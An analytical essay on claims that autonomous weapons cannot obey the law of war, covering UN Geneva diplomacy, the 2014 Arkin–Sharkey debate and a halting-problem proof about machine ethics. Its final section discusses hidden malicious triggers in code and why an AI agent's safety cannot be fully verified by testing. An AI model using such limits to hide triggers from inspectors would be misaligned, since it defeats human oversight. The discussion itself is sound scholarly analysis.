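# Impossibility claims in the diplomacy of autonomous weapons

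## What is being negotiated, and what does the law of war require of an attack?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and they still disagree on whether to ban some of them, regulate them, or rely on existing law. Since 2012 critics have argued that a machine cannot obey the law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Some critics mean that no machine ever could, while others mean only that no machine can yet. To test either claim, we need to know which weapons it covers and what the law requires of an attack.

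### Which weapons count

The definition above is close to those of the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the law of war. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view" and note that Human Rights Watch, a critic of these weapons, shares it. In 2026, delegates at the Geneva talks arrived at a similar characterisation of what UN papers call lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

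Some of the weapons it covers are old. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted it. Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that during an engagement the gun searches for targets, detects them, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. Its targets are military by nature, and few civilians are present where it operates.

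The V2U, a Russian loitering munition, is a newer and more troubling case. It is a drone that flies about until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Ukrainian military intelligence reported that it can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control one, and enough computing power on board to run recognition software. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes from this evidence that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and adds that its use has caused civilian casualties. The word "likely" is fair because the evidence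 comes from wreckage and observed behaviour.

With both weapons, people decide in advance what category of target to attack, and the machine searches for members of it. Sari illustrates this with the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition. A crew can launch a Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile signatures, and dives at the source of any that match. Sari thinks a deployed weapon that handles every step, from discovering a target to approving the strike, is not realistic at present.

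There is disagreement about which weapons count as autonomous. Lundgren and Wood say that landmines do on the standard view. Sari excludes them, arguing that a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and doesn't choose anything. In 2018 the United Kingdom suggested that the Phalanx detects targets without really selecting them.

The breadth of the definition matters because "no autonomous weapon can obey the law of war" is a universal claim, and one lawful use is enough to refute it. When a Phalanx shoots down a missile over open sea, there are no civilians to distinguish from fighters. A critic who accepts the broad definition therefore has to narrow the claim, for instance to weapons that target people or weapons that roam a town for hours. The ICRC (2026) nevertheless urged states in August 2026 not to reduce the scope of their characterisation, because all the later provisions rest on it.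 Those provisions would not apply to a weapon that falls outside the characterisation.

The other way to save the universal claim is to narrow the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the claim may then be true only by definition. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states, and may also be able to change its rules for doing so. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to field it lawfully, so its illegality would follow from the definition alone. The objection works against weapons that rewrite their own rules in the field. But it seems to overstate what Taddeo and Blanchard require, since they make that ability optional and any computer with a memory changes its internal states as it runs. Governments can also use a narrow definition to exclude their own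 weapons. A British military document of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any.

### The forum and its consensus rule

The main forum for these talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through annexed protocols. One protocol covers mines and booby-traps, and a ban on some autonomous weapons could be added as another. The treaty has 128 parties, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

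According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, in 2013 the parties agreed a first mandate to discuss the subject, and they held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of states, also open to international organisations and campaign groups. Its latest mandate, from 2024 to 2026, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker.

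The CCW decides by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal fails if any party objects. In 2021 the GGE could not agree on how to reflect its own deliberations in its report. By August 2026, 66 of the parties, more than half, had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). The CCW's Review Conference still closed in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition.

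Under this rule, campaigners and scholars can raise a claim of impossibility, but it enters an agreed text only if the states that build these weapons accept its inclusion. Those states can keep the claim out without refuting it. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, said its final report did not reflect "the preferred outcome of any single delegation" (automatic transcript, United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). A claim's absence from a GGE text is therefore poor evidence that it is false, and its inclusion does not prove that it is true.

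### What the law requires

Most of the rules in dispute are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". "Can a machine obey the law?" is therefore shorthand for whether a commander who uses an autonomous weapon can still do what the law demands of a commander.

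The first requirement is distinction. Article 48 obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities, so whether a person may be attacked can depend on their conduct and can change within the hour.

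Article 51(4) adds a ban on indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be directed at "a specific military objective" or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm peace research institute, reports that some lawyers accept a class of targets as a "specific military objective", while others dispute this. The disagreement matters for a weapon like the Harpy because its crew may know only the class of target it will attack.

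Fighters can also stop being lawful targets, sometimes within a minute, as when a soldier drops a rifle to surrender. Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat (out of the fight), which means anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts only while that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

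Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm which would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 repeats the test for those who plan or decide upon attacks. The words "expected" and "anticipated" make it a test of foresight, so civilian deaths do not by themselves make an attack unlawful, and an attack that by luck kills no civilians may still have broken the rule. The Protocol gives no figure for "excessive" and no common unit for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

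Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the study of target selection, Sari breaks the duty to verify into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding what the target is in law, and confirming that the thing about to be struck is the thing so classified. Someone in an office can easily decide that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but that decision does not establish whether the shape in front of the sensor is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

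When a weapon finds its own targets, somebody or something has to perform that last task after launch. The ICRC holds that decisions on the lawfulness of an attack "cannot be delegated to machine processes", and that users must satisfy themselves on activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. Sari replies that there is no particular target to verify before launch. If people had to complete every legal determination by then, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The ICRC does not draw that conclusion, since it proposes to prohibit unpredictable and anti-personnel systems and only to restrict the others.

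The reply is strong against an absolute ban on delegation. It is weaker against the ICRC's practical proposal to limit the area, duration and types of target so tightly that the user can be confident in advance about what the weapon will hit. A Phalanx crew on an empty sea is arguably in that position. In the ICRC's sentence, "cannot" means "may not". The sentence is about who holds a duty, and a more accurate machine would not change that.

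Finally, Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer could therefore clear a weapon for use at sea but reject it for use in a city, which is another reason to ask where the weapon in any impossibility claim is supposed to operate. States conduct these reviews themselves, and the Protocol does not require them to publish the results.

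Several governments in the talks never joined the Protocol. The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but did not ratify, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Turkey nonetheless submitted a working paper to the GGE in 2026, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Much of the Protocol's content also binds states outside the treaty as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. Sari notes that this includes the duty to verify targets.

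### Four meanings of "cannot"

The claim that machines cannot comply with the law of war can be about mathematics, language, engineering or ethics, and different evidence would refute it in each case.

A formal claim rests on a theorem of logic or computer science. For example, whether weapon software will ever fire on a civilian is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every possible program. A flaw in the proof or a gap between the theorem and the law would refute such a claim, but better sensors cannot. Article 57 requires what is feasible, so a theorem about every possible case may be sound and still not affect that duty.

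A specification claim is about the rule itself, for example, that nobody can define "civilian" exactly enough for a programmer to turn the definition into code. Writing a definition that gives answers lawyers accept in hard cases would refute this directly. A machine might also learn from examples to apply the rule reliably without a written definition, in which case the claim would be true but would not prevent the machine from applying the rule. The Harpy substitutes "emits the signature of a known hostile radar" for "military objective", but civilians and fighters emit no such signature.

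Capability claims are about how well a technology performs at a particular time. One example is "The cameras and software on today's drones cannot tell a farmer with a tool from a fighter with a rifle." Tests under realistic conditions could refute this claim, this year or in ten years, but success against tanks in a desert would not count as success against people in a market. Capability claims in favour of the weapons need the same sort of evidence. Russia made one in September 2026, when, according to the United Nations transcript, it told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that it already saw big advantages in the weapons for reducing harm.

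Only argument, not a test result, can refute a moral claim. One such claim is that a machine does wrong even when it kills a lawful target, because it does not understand what a life is worth. Another is that a machine's output is never a judgement. An opponent might reply that the wrongness of a killing depends on who dies and why, or that the person who launched the weapon supplied the judgement. If the law itself requires a kind of judgement that machines lack, as some critics say the proportionality rule does, the moral claim becomes a legal one.

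Diplomats often treated all four claims as one, which hurt the debate because people replied to a different claim from the one at issue. For example, a government might answer a moral objection with accuracy figures, or a critic shown a machine that passes the test might reply that no machine can truly understand the law.

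## How did the claim that machines cannot obey the law reach the UN?

By 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, was publishing warnings about armed robots. Sharkey doubted that a robot could tell civilians from fighters, and wrote that doing so at a human level "may be computationally intractable", meaning that it would take more time or memory than any real computer could supply. Sharkey hedged this claim by opening the sentence with "I suspect". Sharkey also wrote that, at this point, we cannot rely on machines ever matching human soldiers at distinction. A hurried reader could mistake this for the much stronger claim that machines never will.

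### From a suspicion to a campaign

In 2009 Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. A year later Mark Gubrud, another member, presented the first version of the group's Berlin Statement. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, Gubrud (2012) recalls proposing "machines shall not decide to kill" as the core of a treaty. Gubrud writes that the group never claimed that law, philosophy or science could prove its belief true, but "declared a new principle." The essay is personal, and ICRAC had not endorsed it. If Gubrud's memory is right, the founding demand was a moral claim that did not depend on machines being bad at anything.

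Article 36, a British group named after the rule on weapons reviews, also called for a ban in March 2012, and the ICRC later reprinted the call in its legal casebook. But Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, published on 19 November 2012, was the text that put the legal argument in front of governments.

Human Rights Watch claimed without hedging that autonomous weapons could not obey the laws of war. It argued that a soldier has to understand the intentions behind a person's actions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, "something a robot could not do". It considered two remedies that roboticists had proposed, algorithms that analyse combat in numbers and "strong" AI that would try to mimic human thought. Even with these, it concluded, the weapons "would lack the human qualities necessary to meet the rules". It was less certain about the Martens Clause, an old provision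 in the law of war that appeals to humanity and the public conscience, saying only that the weapons would "likely" contravene it. Human Rights Watch was thus more certain about what future machines could do than about how to read a legal clause, though a human rights organisation would seem better placed to judge the clause.

Human Rights Watch extended its conclusion to machines built to mimic human thought, so it is hard to see what test result could count against it. The example of the frightened civilian, however, sounds like a testable claim about what machines can do.

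### The Heyns report and the road to Geneva

In 2010 the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council, had already asked for an expert group on robotic weapons. The next Special Rapporteur, the South African law professor Christof Heyns, made these weapons the main theme of a report dated 9 April 2013.

Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, wrote that "some argue" robots could never meet the law's requirements, and cited *Losing Humanity* in a footnote to the passage. Heyns did not adopt this view, and wrote that the answer to whether such weapons would always or never satisfy distinction and proportionality was "probably less absolute". A weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but one that had to tell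 a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

Heyns weakened the critics' points. Human Rights Watch had written that a robot could not understand intentions, but Heyns, citing the same organisation, called the problem "a significant obstacle". Heyns cited Sharkey on the poor quality of existing sensors but left out Sharkey's suspicion about intractability. Heyns wrote that it "remains to be seen" how far programmers can translate into code the ideas lawyers use to judge proportionality, such as common sense and good faith. Heyns also included an argument in favour of robots, that they can wait until someone shoots at them, whereas a frightened soldier may fire first. Heyns concluded that "it is foreseeable that they could comply under certain circumstances", especially alongside human soldiers.

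Heyns was much firmer on the moral claim. He argued that decisions over life and death may call for compassion and intuition, which humans might possess and robots "definitely do not". Even if the machines obeyed the law and saved lives overall, he wrote, it might still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, and if it is, nothing else could justify using them. He therefore separated the moral claim from the legal one, which *Losing Humanity* had not done.

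The hedge also affected what Heyns could ask for. He recommended national moratoria and an expert panel, which suit a claim that may turn out to be false. Human Rights Watch wanted a permanent ban before the weapons existed, and "could not" supports that better than "cannot yet". The stronger premise wasn't necessary, though, since Sharkey kept the hedge and still opposed the weapons, partly because he feared they would spread.

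Heyns presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) describes this as the first time states discussed the subject in an international forum, and quotes Heyns warning of "mechanical slaughter". Twenty states responded. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), six of them (Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States) wanted the CCW to take the matter up. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition founded in 2013 and now called Stop Killer Robots.

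The CCW's parties agreed on 15 November 2013 to hold a four-day meeting the following May. Any party could have blocked it, but a mandate to talk committed them to nothing, and none did. On 14 November, the Holy See's representative in Geneva, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, had given a speech mostly about drones. Tomasi (2013), in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, described automated systems' inability "to make moral judgments over life and death" as "most critical". This early impossibility claim by a CCW party was a moral one.

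Preparatory meetings followed. The ICRC held the most important one in Geneva from 26 to 28 March 2014, with officials from 21 states and 13 independent experts. The ICRC (2014) published the main points with a warning that they did not necessarily reflect "a convergence of views", and presented them to the CCW on the first morning of its May meeting. Wareham, summarising that presentation, mentions "differing views" on whether existing law was adequate, and a recognition that people should keep control over selecting and attacking targets. So the diplomats who had attended the March meeting knew that the experts were divided.

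Meanwhile, the campaign lobbied governments directly. In March it sent its members sample "talking points" for the May meeting, and it brought forty campaigners to Geneva. Its four lunchtime events each drew more than a hundred delegates, according to Wareham.

### The debate of 13 May 2014

The UN secretariat counted 87 countries at the May meeting and called it a record turnout (elsewhere Wareham gives 86). On the first afternoon the delegates heard Sharkey debate Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who had proposed an "ethical governor", software to make military robots comply with the law of war. The CCW's programme (2014) lists the debate as "The pros and cons of LAWS", in a technical session chaired by Germany. Wareham does not record who invited the two men. It was presumably the meeting's chair, the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who set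 out the agenda and whom the parties had given the job of convening the meeting.

The two speakers had been disagreeing in public since at least 2010, and the UN distributed articles to prepare delegates for the debate, as Siegel (2014) reported the next day in *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN*. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* argues only that "it may be possible to ultimately create" robots that cause fewer civilian casualties than human soldiers do, and that calls for an outright ban are therefore premature.

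Wareham, whose coalition included Sharkey's group, gives the fullest account of what they told delegates. She reports that Arkin called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain" and said that the weapons, if properly developed and deployed, could save civilian lives by behaving "more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". Arkin opposed a ban but said that the weapons should be deployed only if they could comply with the law. He supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and knew whether the humanitarian benefits were real.

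Sharkey replied that decades of research and funding had produced no reliable way for a fully autonomous weapon to comply with distinction. In Wareham's paraphrase, he also said the weapons would be unable for "the foreseeable future" to comply with proportionality, which calls for the judgement of an experienced commander. Both are time-limited capability claims. Sharkey also made the specification claim that there is no quantitative way to balance military advantage against civilian deaths. He warned that computers are unreliable and open to interference, that nobody can determine how the weapons will behave in unanticipated circumstances against an enemy who adapts, and that they would spread well beyond the limited uses Arkin had in mind. Intractability does not come up in the summary.

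The two positions overlap. "Perhaps eventually" and "not in the foreseeable future" can both be true, and both men thought that a weapon that could not comply with the law should not be used. They disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Arkin wanted research to continue under a moratorium, while Sharkey thought that investment on that scale would itself spread the weapons widely before anyone had shown that they worked.

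When the floor opened for questions, the room was silent until Jody Williams, a Nobel Peace laureate and campaigner, asked Arkin when the military-industrial complex had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. A Chinese delegate, speaking personally, objected to designing "even more lethal ways of killing". Sierra Leone asked Arkin about his optimism, and Mali and a US Naval Academy expert also questioned him. Wareham lists no questions for Sharkey. If the list is complete, nobody asked how long the foreseeable future was, or what a robot would have to do to prove Sharkey wrong.

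Simon-Michel wrote his four-page report to the parties under his own responsibility, so no state had to endorse it. The highlights that Wareham passes on give no winner for the exchange between Arkin and Sharkey. Delegates asked whether a machine could become capable of "moral reasoning and human judgment", which the report treats as the basis for respecting the law of war, and whether anyone could program values and ethics. In the legal part, they examined whether the weapons were compatible with existing law. By the end of the week, the claim that machines cannot comply had entered the record as a question, mostly about morality. Sharkey's point about the state of the technology, which delegates could have checked, seems to have had less influence.

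### Which states said that machines cannot comply?

Many governments expressed concern in May 2014, but few made impossibility claims. In the table, the Holy See's wording comes from the full text of its speech. The rest comes from Wareham's summaries, which she describes as thumbnails and not a complete record.

| State | Wording, May 2014 | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | the weapons "cannot be programmed to comply" | specification, with a moral claim beside it |
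| Holy See | compliance requires "human qualities that they inherently lack" | moral, applied to the law |
| Mexico | the weapons "cannot comply with key principles" | no reason recorded |
| Austria | "serious doubts" whether they "can ever comply" | doubt attributed to lawyers and roboticists |
| Cuba | "serious concerns" about their ability to comply | capability, as a worry |
| Sweden | the law "effectively precludes the use", at this stage | capability |
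| Japan | "questionable" whether they could comply | capability, as a doubt |
| United Kingdom | the technology "is not there and may never be" | capability |

Only Pakistan, the Holy See and Mexico said "cannot" without qualification, though on the last day Mexico spoke of "a feeling" that the weapons cannot comply with the law, particularly with distinction. Sweden expected that technology might overcome the problem. Five states asked for a ban that week. Pakistan and the Holy See were among them, but Cuba, Ecuador and Egypt asked for one without claiming that compliance was impossible. Ecuador objected that it is unacceptable to assign fundamental decisions about life and death to these weapons. Austria had earlier expressed "serious doubts", but on the final morning it went further and said that weapons without meaningful human control contravene the law of war, an objection that would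 apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

Arkin and Sharkey cannot have prompted the two firmest statements, because Pakistan and the Holy See had already made them in the opening exchange. The wording of both suggests earlier sources. Human Rights Watch had written that the weapons "would lack the human qualities necessary to meet the rules", and Tomasi's sentence about "human qualities that they inherently lack" is nearly the same. Heyns had warned of "a potential accountability gap or vacuum", and in May 2014 both Tomasi and Pakistan spoke of an "accountability vacuum", without "potential". Shared phrases don't prove borrowing, but it is the most likely explanation because the chain of documents was short and many of the same people attended the meetings.

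Besides the sentence about human qualities, the full text of Tomasi's speech in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) contains a specification claim, that telling a combatant from a civilian, or weighing military gain against suffering, "is not reducible to technical matters of programming". Tomasi then took up Arkin's ethical governor and said that programming a machine to comply technically with distinction and proportionality, "even if possible, is not sufficient". The "even if" suggests he was not sure that compliance is impossible. The most natural reading is that he objected mainly to the absence of a human being from the decision, and that the legal impossibility was a supporting argument he did not need.

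Vatican Radio's *Vatican official voices opposition to automated weapons systems* (2014), published two days after the speech, dropped the qualification. It opened by reporting that, however sophisticated their algorithms, such weapons "could never comply with international human rights law". Tomasi had used "never" to make a different claim, that the weapons "can never replace the human capacity for moral reasoning". The story also replaced humanitarian law with human rights law, which is a separate body of rules.

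The speech also provides a check on Wareham's summaries. She reports that Tomasi asked whether machines could truly replace humans in these decisions and answered "no", but she leaves out his sentence about qualities the machines inherently lack, which is the closest he came to saying that they could not obey the law. If she shortened other speeches in the same way, Cuba or Egypt may have said more than the table shows.

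Pakistan kept repeating its conclusion without giving the reason. UN Geneva (2014) reports that later in May Pakistan told the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, that introducing the weapons would be "illegal, unethical, inhumane and unaccountable". Its ambassador, Zamir Akram, used the same four adjectives in New York that October, according to Aaj News' *Pakistan calls for ban on autonomous weapons* (2014). The claim of illegality is difficult to test in this form, because it could rest on poor sensors, on a rule that no programmer can write down, or on a principle of humanity.

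No state in Wareham's summaries repeated Sharkey's word "intractable" or appealed to a theorem. The closest thing to a formal claim that week came from Sharkey's own group of scientists, ICRAC. Heather Roff, speaking for the group, argued that autonomous systems are by definition probabilistic and therefore unpredictable, which makes effective control impossible. This does not follow, because artillery shells also scatter at random, and gunners control their fire by knowing how wide the scatter is. A weapon is beyond control when nobody knows the odds, and whether anyone can know them for an autonomous weapon in a town would have to be tested. In a separate statement ICRAC mostly kept Sharkey's hedge, saying that compliance "cannot be guaranteed for foreseeable future". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch left the hedge out and told the meeting that the weapons' inability to comply with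 existing law was "a major problem", as though the inability were an established fact.

Docherty was answering a panel of three lawyers, Nils Melzer, Matthew Waxman and Marco Sassòli, none of whom thought the weapons inherently illegal. Sassòli accepted that computers could not yet distinguish civilians from combatants but assumed that one day they would, and said it was not technically impossible to build robots as good at it as existing soldiers. Pakistan noted that the panel was unanimous and called its approach "highly debatable", arguing that this was "a killing machine" and not an ordinary weapon. Docherty pointed out that other legal experts, none of whom the organisers had put on the panel, disagreed with it. The next morning, Israel's delegate said it was "unfounded" to argue that such weapons could "never" reach certain capabilities.

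### The meetings of 2015 and 2016

Ninety countries came to the second meeting, in April 2015. Wareham (2015) records in *Report on Activities* that Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan again asked for a ban, and that Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them for the first time. Egypt was absent. Most of the arguments she summarises from the opening debate are about morality and control. Chile called it unacceptable for a machine to decide who lives and who dies, and China found the "prospect of cold-blooded killing" worrisome. Eighteen of the 32 states that spoke expressed interest in meaningful human control, the demand that people keep real control over each attack. Israel suggested that prudent use of the weapons might even promote compliance with the law.

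The Holy See's "cannot" had also shifted since 2014, from what machines are unable to do to what humans are unable to control. Tomasi now said that it would be wise to prohibit lethal robots "that cannot be effectively controlled by humans", in the words of Vatican Radio (2015). That wording would not cover a robot that humans could effectively control. At the third meeting, in April 2016, his successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, spoke for the Holy See. Vatican Radio's *Permanent Observer* (2016) carried the speech under a headline about "false security", a danger that Heyns had named in 2013.

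Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the experts at the 2015 meeting, urged delegates to act soon because artificial intelligence was progressing rapidly. His argument implies that the weapons are dangerous because they will work, which is in tension with the claim that machines cannot comply with the law. A campaigner can consistently hold that a machine will be very good at finding people and very bad at judging which of them it may lawfully kill. But to a diplomat listening to both arguments, faster progress must have sounded like a reason to doubt that machines would never be able to comply.

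## Has anyone proved mathematically that a machine must fail?

Yes, but the proof concerns a narrower task than the question suggests. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a situation in which one of two actions is clearly right and all the facts are available, and proves that no computer can always recognise the right action. The paper responds to the suggestion that programming the Geneva Conventions into a robot could make it morally superior to a soldier. The proof is sound, but it is hard to draw a conclusion about weapons from it.

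### Four trolley cases

The argument builds up through four versions of the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics. In the simplest, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of children, and you can switch it to a track where it will severely injure some workmen instead. Neither choice is simply right, so a robot's difficulty in choosing would not be evidence of a limitation specific to robots.

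The other cases each have a right answer. Suppose the trolley is about to roll harmlessly onto an abandoned track, but a notorious villainess is standing at the switch, apparently ready to send it towards the workmen. You are too far away to do anything except shoot her. She is in fact renouncing evil and will leave the switch alone, so you should not shoot. But you can't know this, because it depends on a choice she is still free to make. Or suppose she does pull the lever, but the switch has rusted and won't move. You should not shoot then either, but you can't know that because nobody has told you about the rust. Englert and colleagues accept that a human would do no better than a robot in any of these cases.

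In their last case, the robot has all the information it needs. The railway is installing an automatic control for the switch, and the engineer who wrote its software is the villainess, supposedly reformed. She may have hidden a trigger in it, such as a date or a sequence of signals, that will send a train into the workmen. She hands over the complete source code. A robot must detain her while it checks the code, release her if the code is safe on every possible input, and keep her in custody if it is not. The code determines which one of these two final actions is right, but no program can choose correctly for every piece of software she might hand in.

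In a stricter version, she also promises that her software always finishes quickly. This rules out endless loops, but the proof shows that it does not help the robot enough.

### The halting problem

The proof rests on a theorem Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen for any given program and input. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case.

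Running the program can confirm that it stops but never that it will run forever, because a program still running after a year may stop the next day.

The proof starts by supposing that a program H can always determine correctly whether a given program will finish on a given input. We could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P as its input. D uses H to check whether P would finish when run on P's own text. If H outputs yes, D enters an endless loop. If H outputs no, D stops.

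When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H answers that it will finish, and stops if H answers that it won't. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so H cannot exist.

Every proposed checker gives a wrong answer or no answer on infinitely many programs. But no single program makes every checker fail, because once someone finds a program on which a checker fails, they can add the right answer by hand. The improved checker will still fail on other programs.

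### From halting to hidden lines of code

Railway control software is meant to keep running, so the robot must determine whether it will ever execute a particular line, such as the one that sends the train towards the workmen, rather than whether it will halt. Proposition 10 of the paper states that this is undecidable too, even for programs guaranteed to finish within *c·n + c* steps on any input of *n* bits, where *c* is a known constant.

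Englert and colleagues prove it by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could answer the new question could also solve the halting problem. Take any program B and any input *y*, and suppose we want to know whether B halts on *y*. From these we build a new program A, which works as follows:

1. A stores B and *y*, and accepts any string of bits as its own input. Call the length of that string *n*.
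2. A runs B on *y* for *n* steps. It uses only the length of the string and ignores what is in it.
3. If B halts within those *n* steps, A jumps to line *i* and stops there.
4. If B has not halted by then, A jumps to a different line and stops there.

Running B for *n* steps and keeping count takes time proportional to *n*, so A always finishes quickly and meets the guarantee. If B halts on *y* after 5,000 steps, A reaches line *i* on every input of 5,000 bits or more, and if B never halts, A never reaches it. A can therefore reach line *i* exactly when B halts on *y*. A program that could always tell whether A can reach line *i* could also always tell whether B halts on *y*, which Turing proved no program can do.

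Suppose B searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Line *i* is then reachable exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A robot inspector that could always spot unreachable code could therefore settle that conjecture and many others like it.

The paper then moves the case to war. It imagines a near future in which cars drive themselves in convoys linked by Bluetooth. Terrorists tamper with the control software and whole convoys crash, killing hundreds of people. The army sends autonomous drones to land on suspicious cars, buses and lorries and check the program that each autopilot is running. The drone must use deadly force to stop the convoy if, and only if, the program is malicious. Whether it is malicious depends on whether certain lines ever run, so every possible drone will fail on some programs.

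The example is legally odd. Passengers on a hijacked bus are civilians, and malicious software in the autopilot does not make them lawful targets. A commander would have to weigh their deaths against what stopping the convoy would achieve. Englert and colleagues skip this step because they rely on "common utilitarian agreement" about which of the two options is better.

Some popular accounts misstated the result. On 19 November 2014 the technology forum Slashdot carried a post by KentuckyFC headlined *Halting Problem Proves That Lethal Robots Cannot Correctly Decide To Kill Humans*, although the result was only that they cannot always decide correctly. Big Think's *Robot Algorithms Can’t Answer Ethical Dilemmas, Say Programmers and Ethicists* wrongly described the halting problem as moral calculations endlessly complicated by competing possibilities. The technology site Motherboard was more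 careful, noting that the halting problem does not stop anyone from proving that a particular program does the right thing.

### From the theorem to real weapons

Mike James, a programming writer, pointed out in 2014 that Turing's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, which no drone has. A machine with finite memory has only finitely many configurations, so it must either stop or return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself for ever. Anyone who watches for long enough will see one or the other, so whether the machine stops is decidable in principle.

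James was right about that, but he miscounted the configurations. A machine with X internal states and a tape of N cells, each holding one of S symbols, has X·N·S^N configurations, because there are X possible states, N positions for the reading head, and S^N possible contents of the tape. The last factor is by far the largest. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits and has 2^8192 possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits, which is more than any computer will ever step through.

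There might be a cleverer method than stepping through every configuration, but it would have limits too. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study AI agents that consist of a language model and a computer on which it can run programs. If the agent's memory, running time and the size of the values it handles are all limited, whether it will ever run a dangerous program is decidable. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists strongly believe that no method solves all cases of such a problem quickly, though they have not proved it.

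A tester who can only watch what an agent does must observe at least (B+1)^L + L − 1 situations to be right about every possible agent, where L is the number of entries the agent keeps in memory and B is the largest value an entry can take. For an agent that remembers a hundred ones and zeros, this is more than 10^30 situations. Field trials alone therefore cannot rule out a well-hidden trigger in a weapon.

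Inspecting a program is possible in principle if the machine has finite memory, but in the worst case it takes too much computation to be feasible. This is closer to Sharkey's earlier suspicion about intractability, although he was discussing the recognition of civilians rather than the inspection of programs.

The finite length of the input also matters. In the reduction, an input reaches line *i* only if it has at least as many bits as B takes steps. If B needs more steps than the railway control will receive bits in thirty years of service, the line will never run during that time, even though a longer input would reach it. An inspector who asks only about those thirty years is asking a decidable question.

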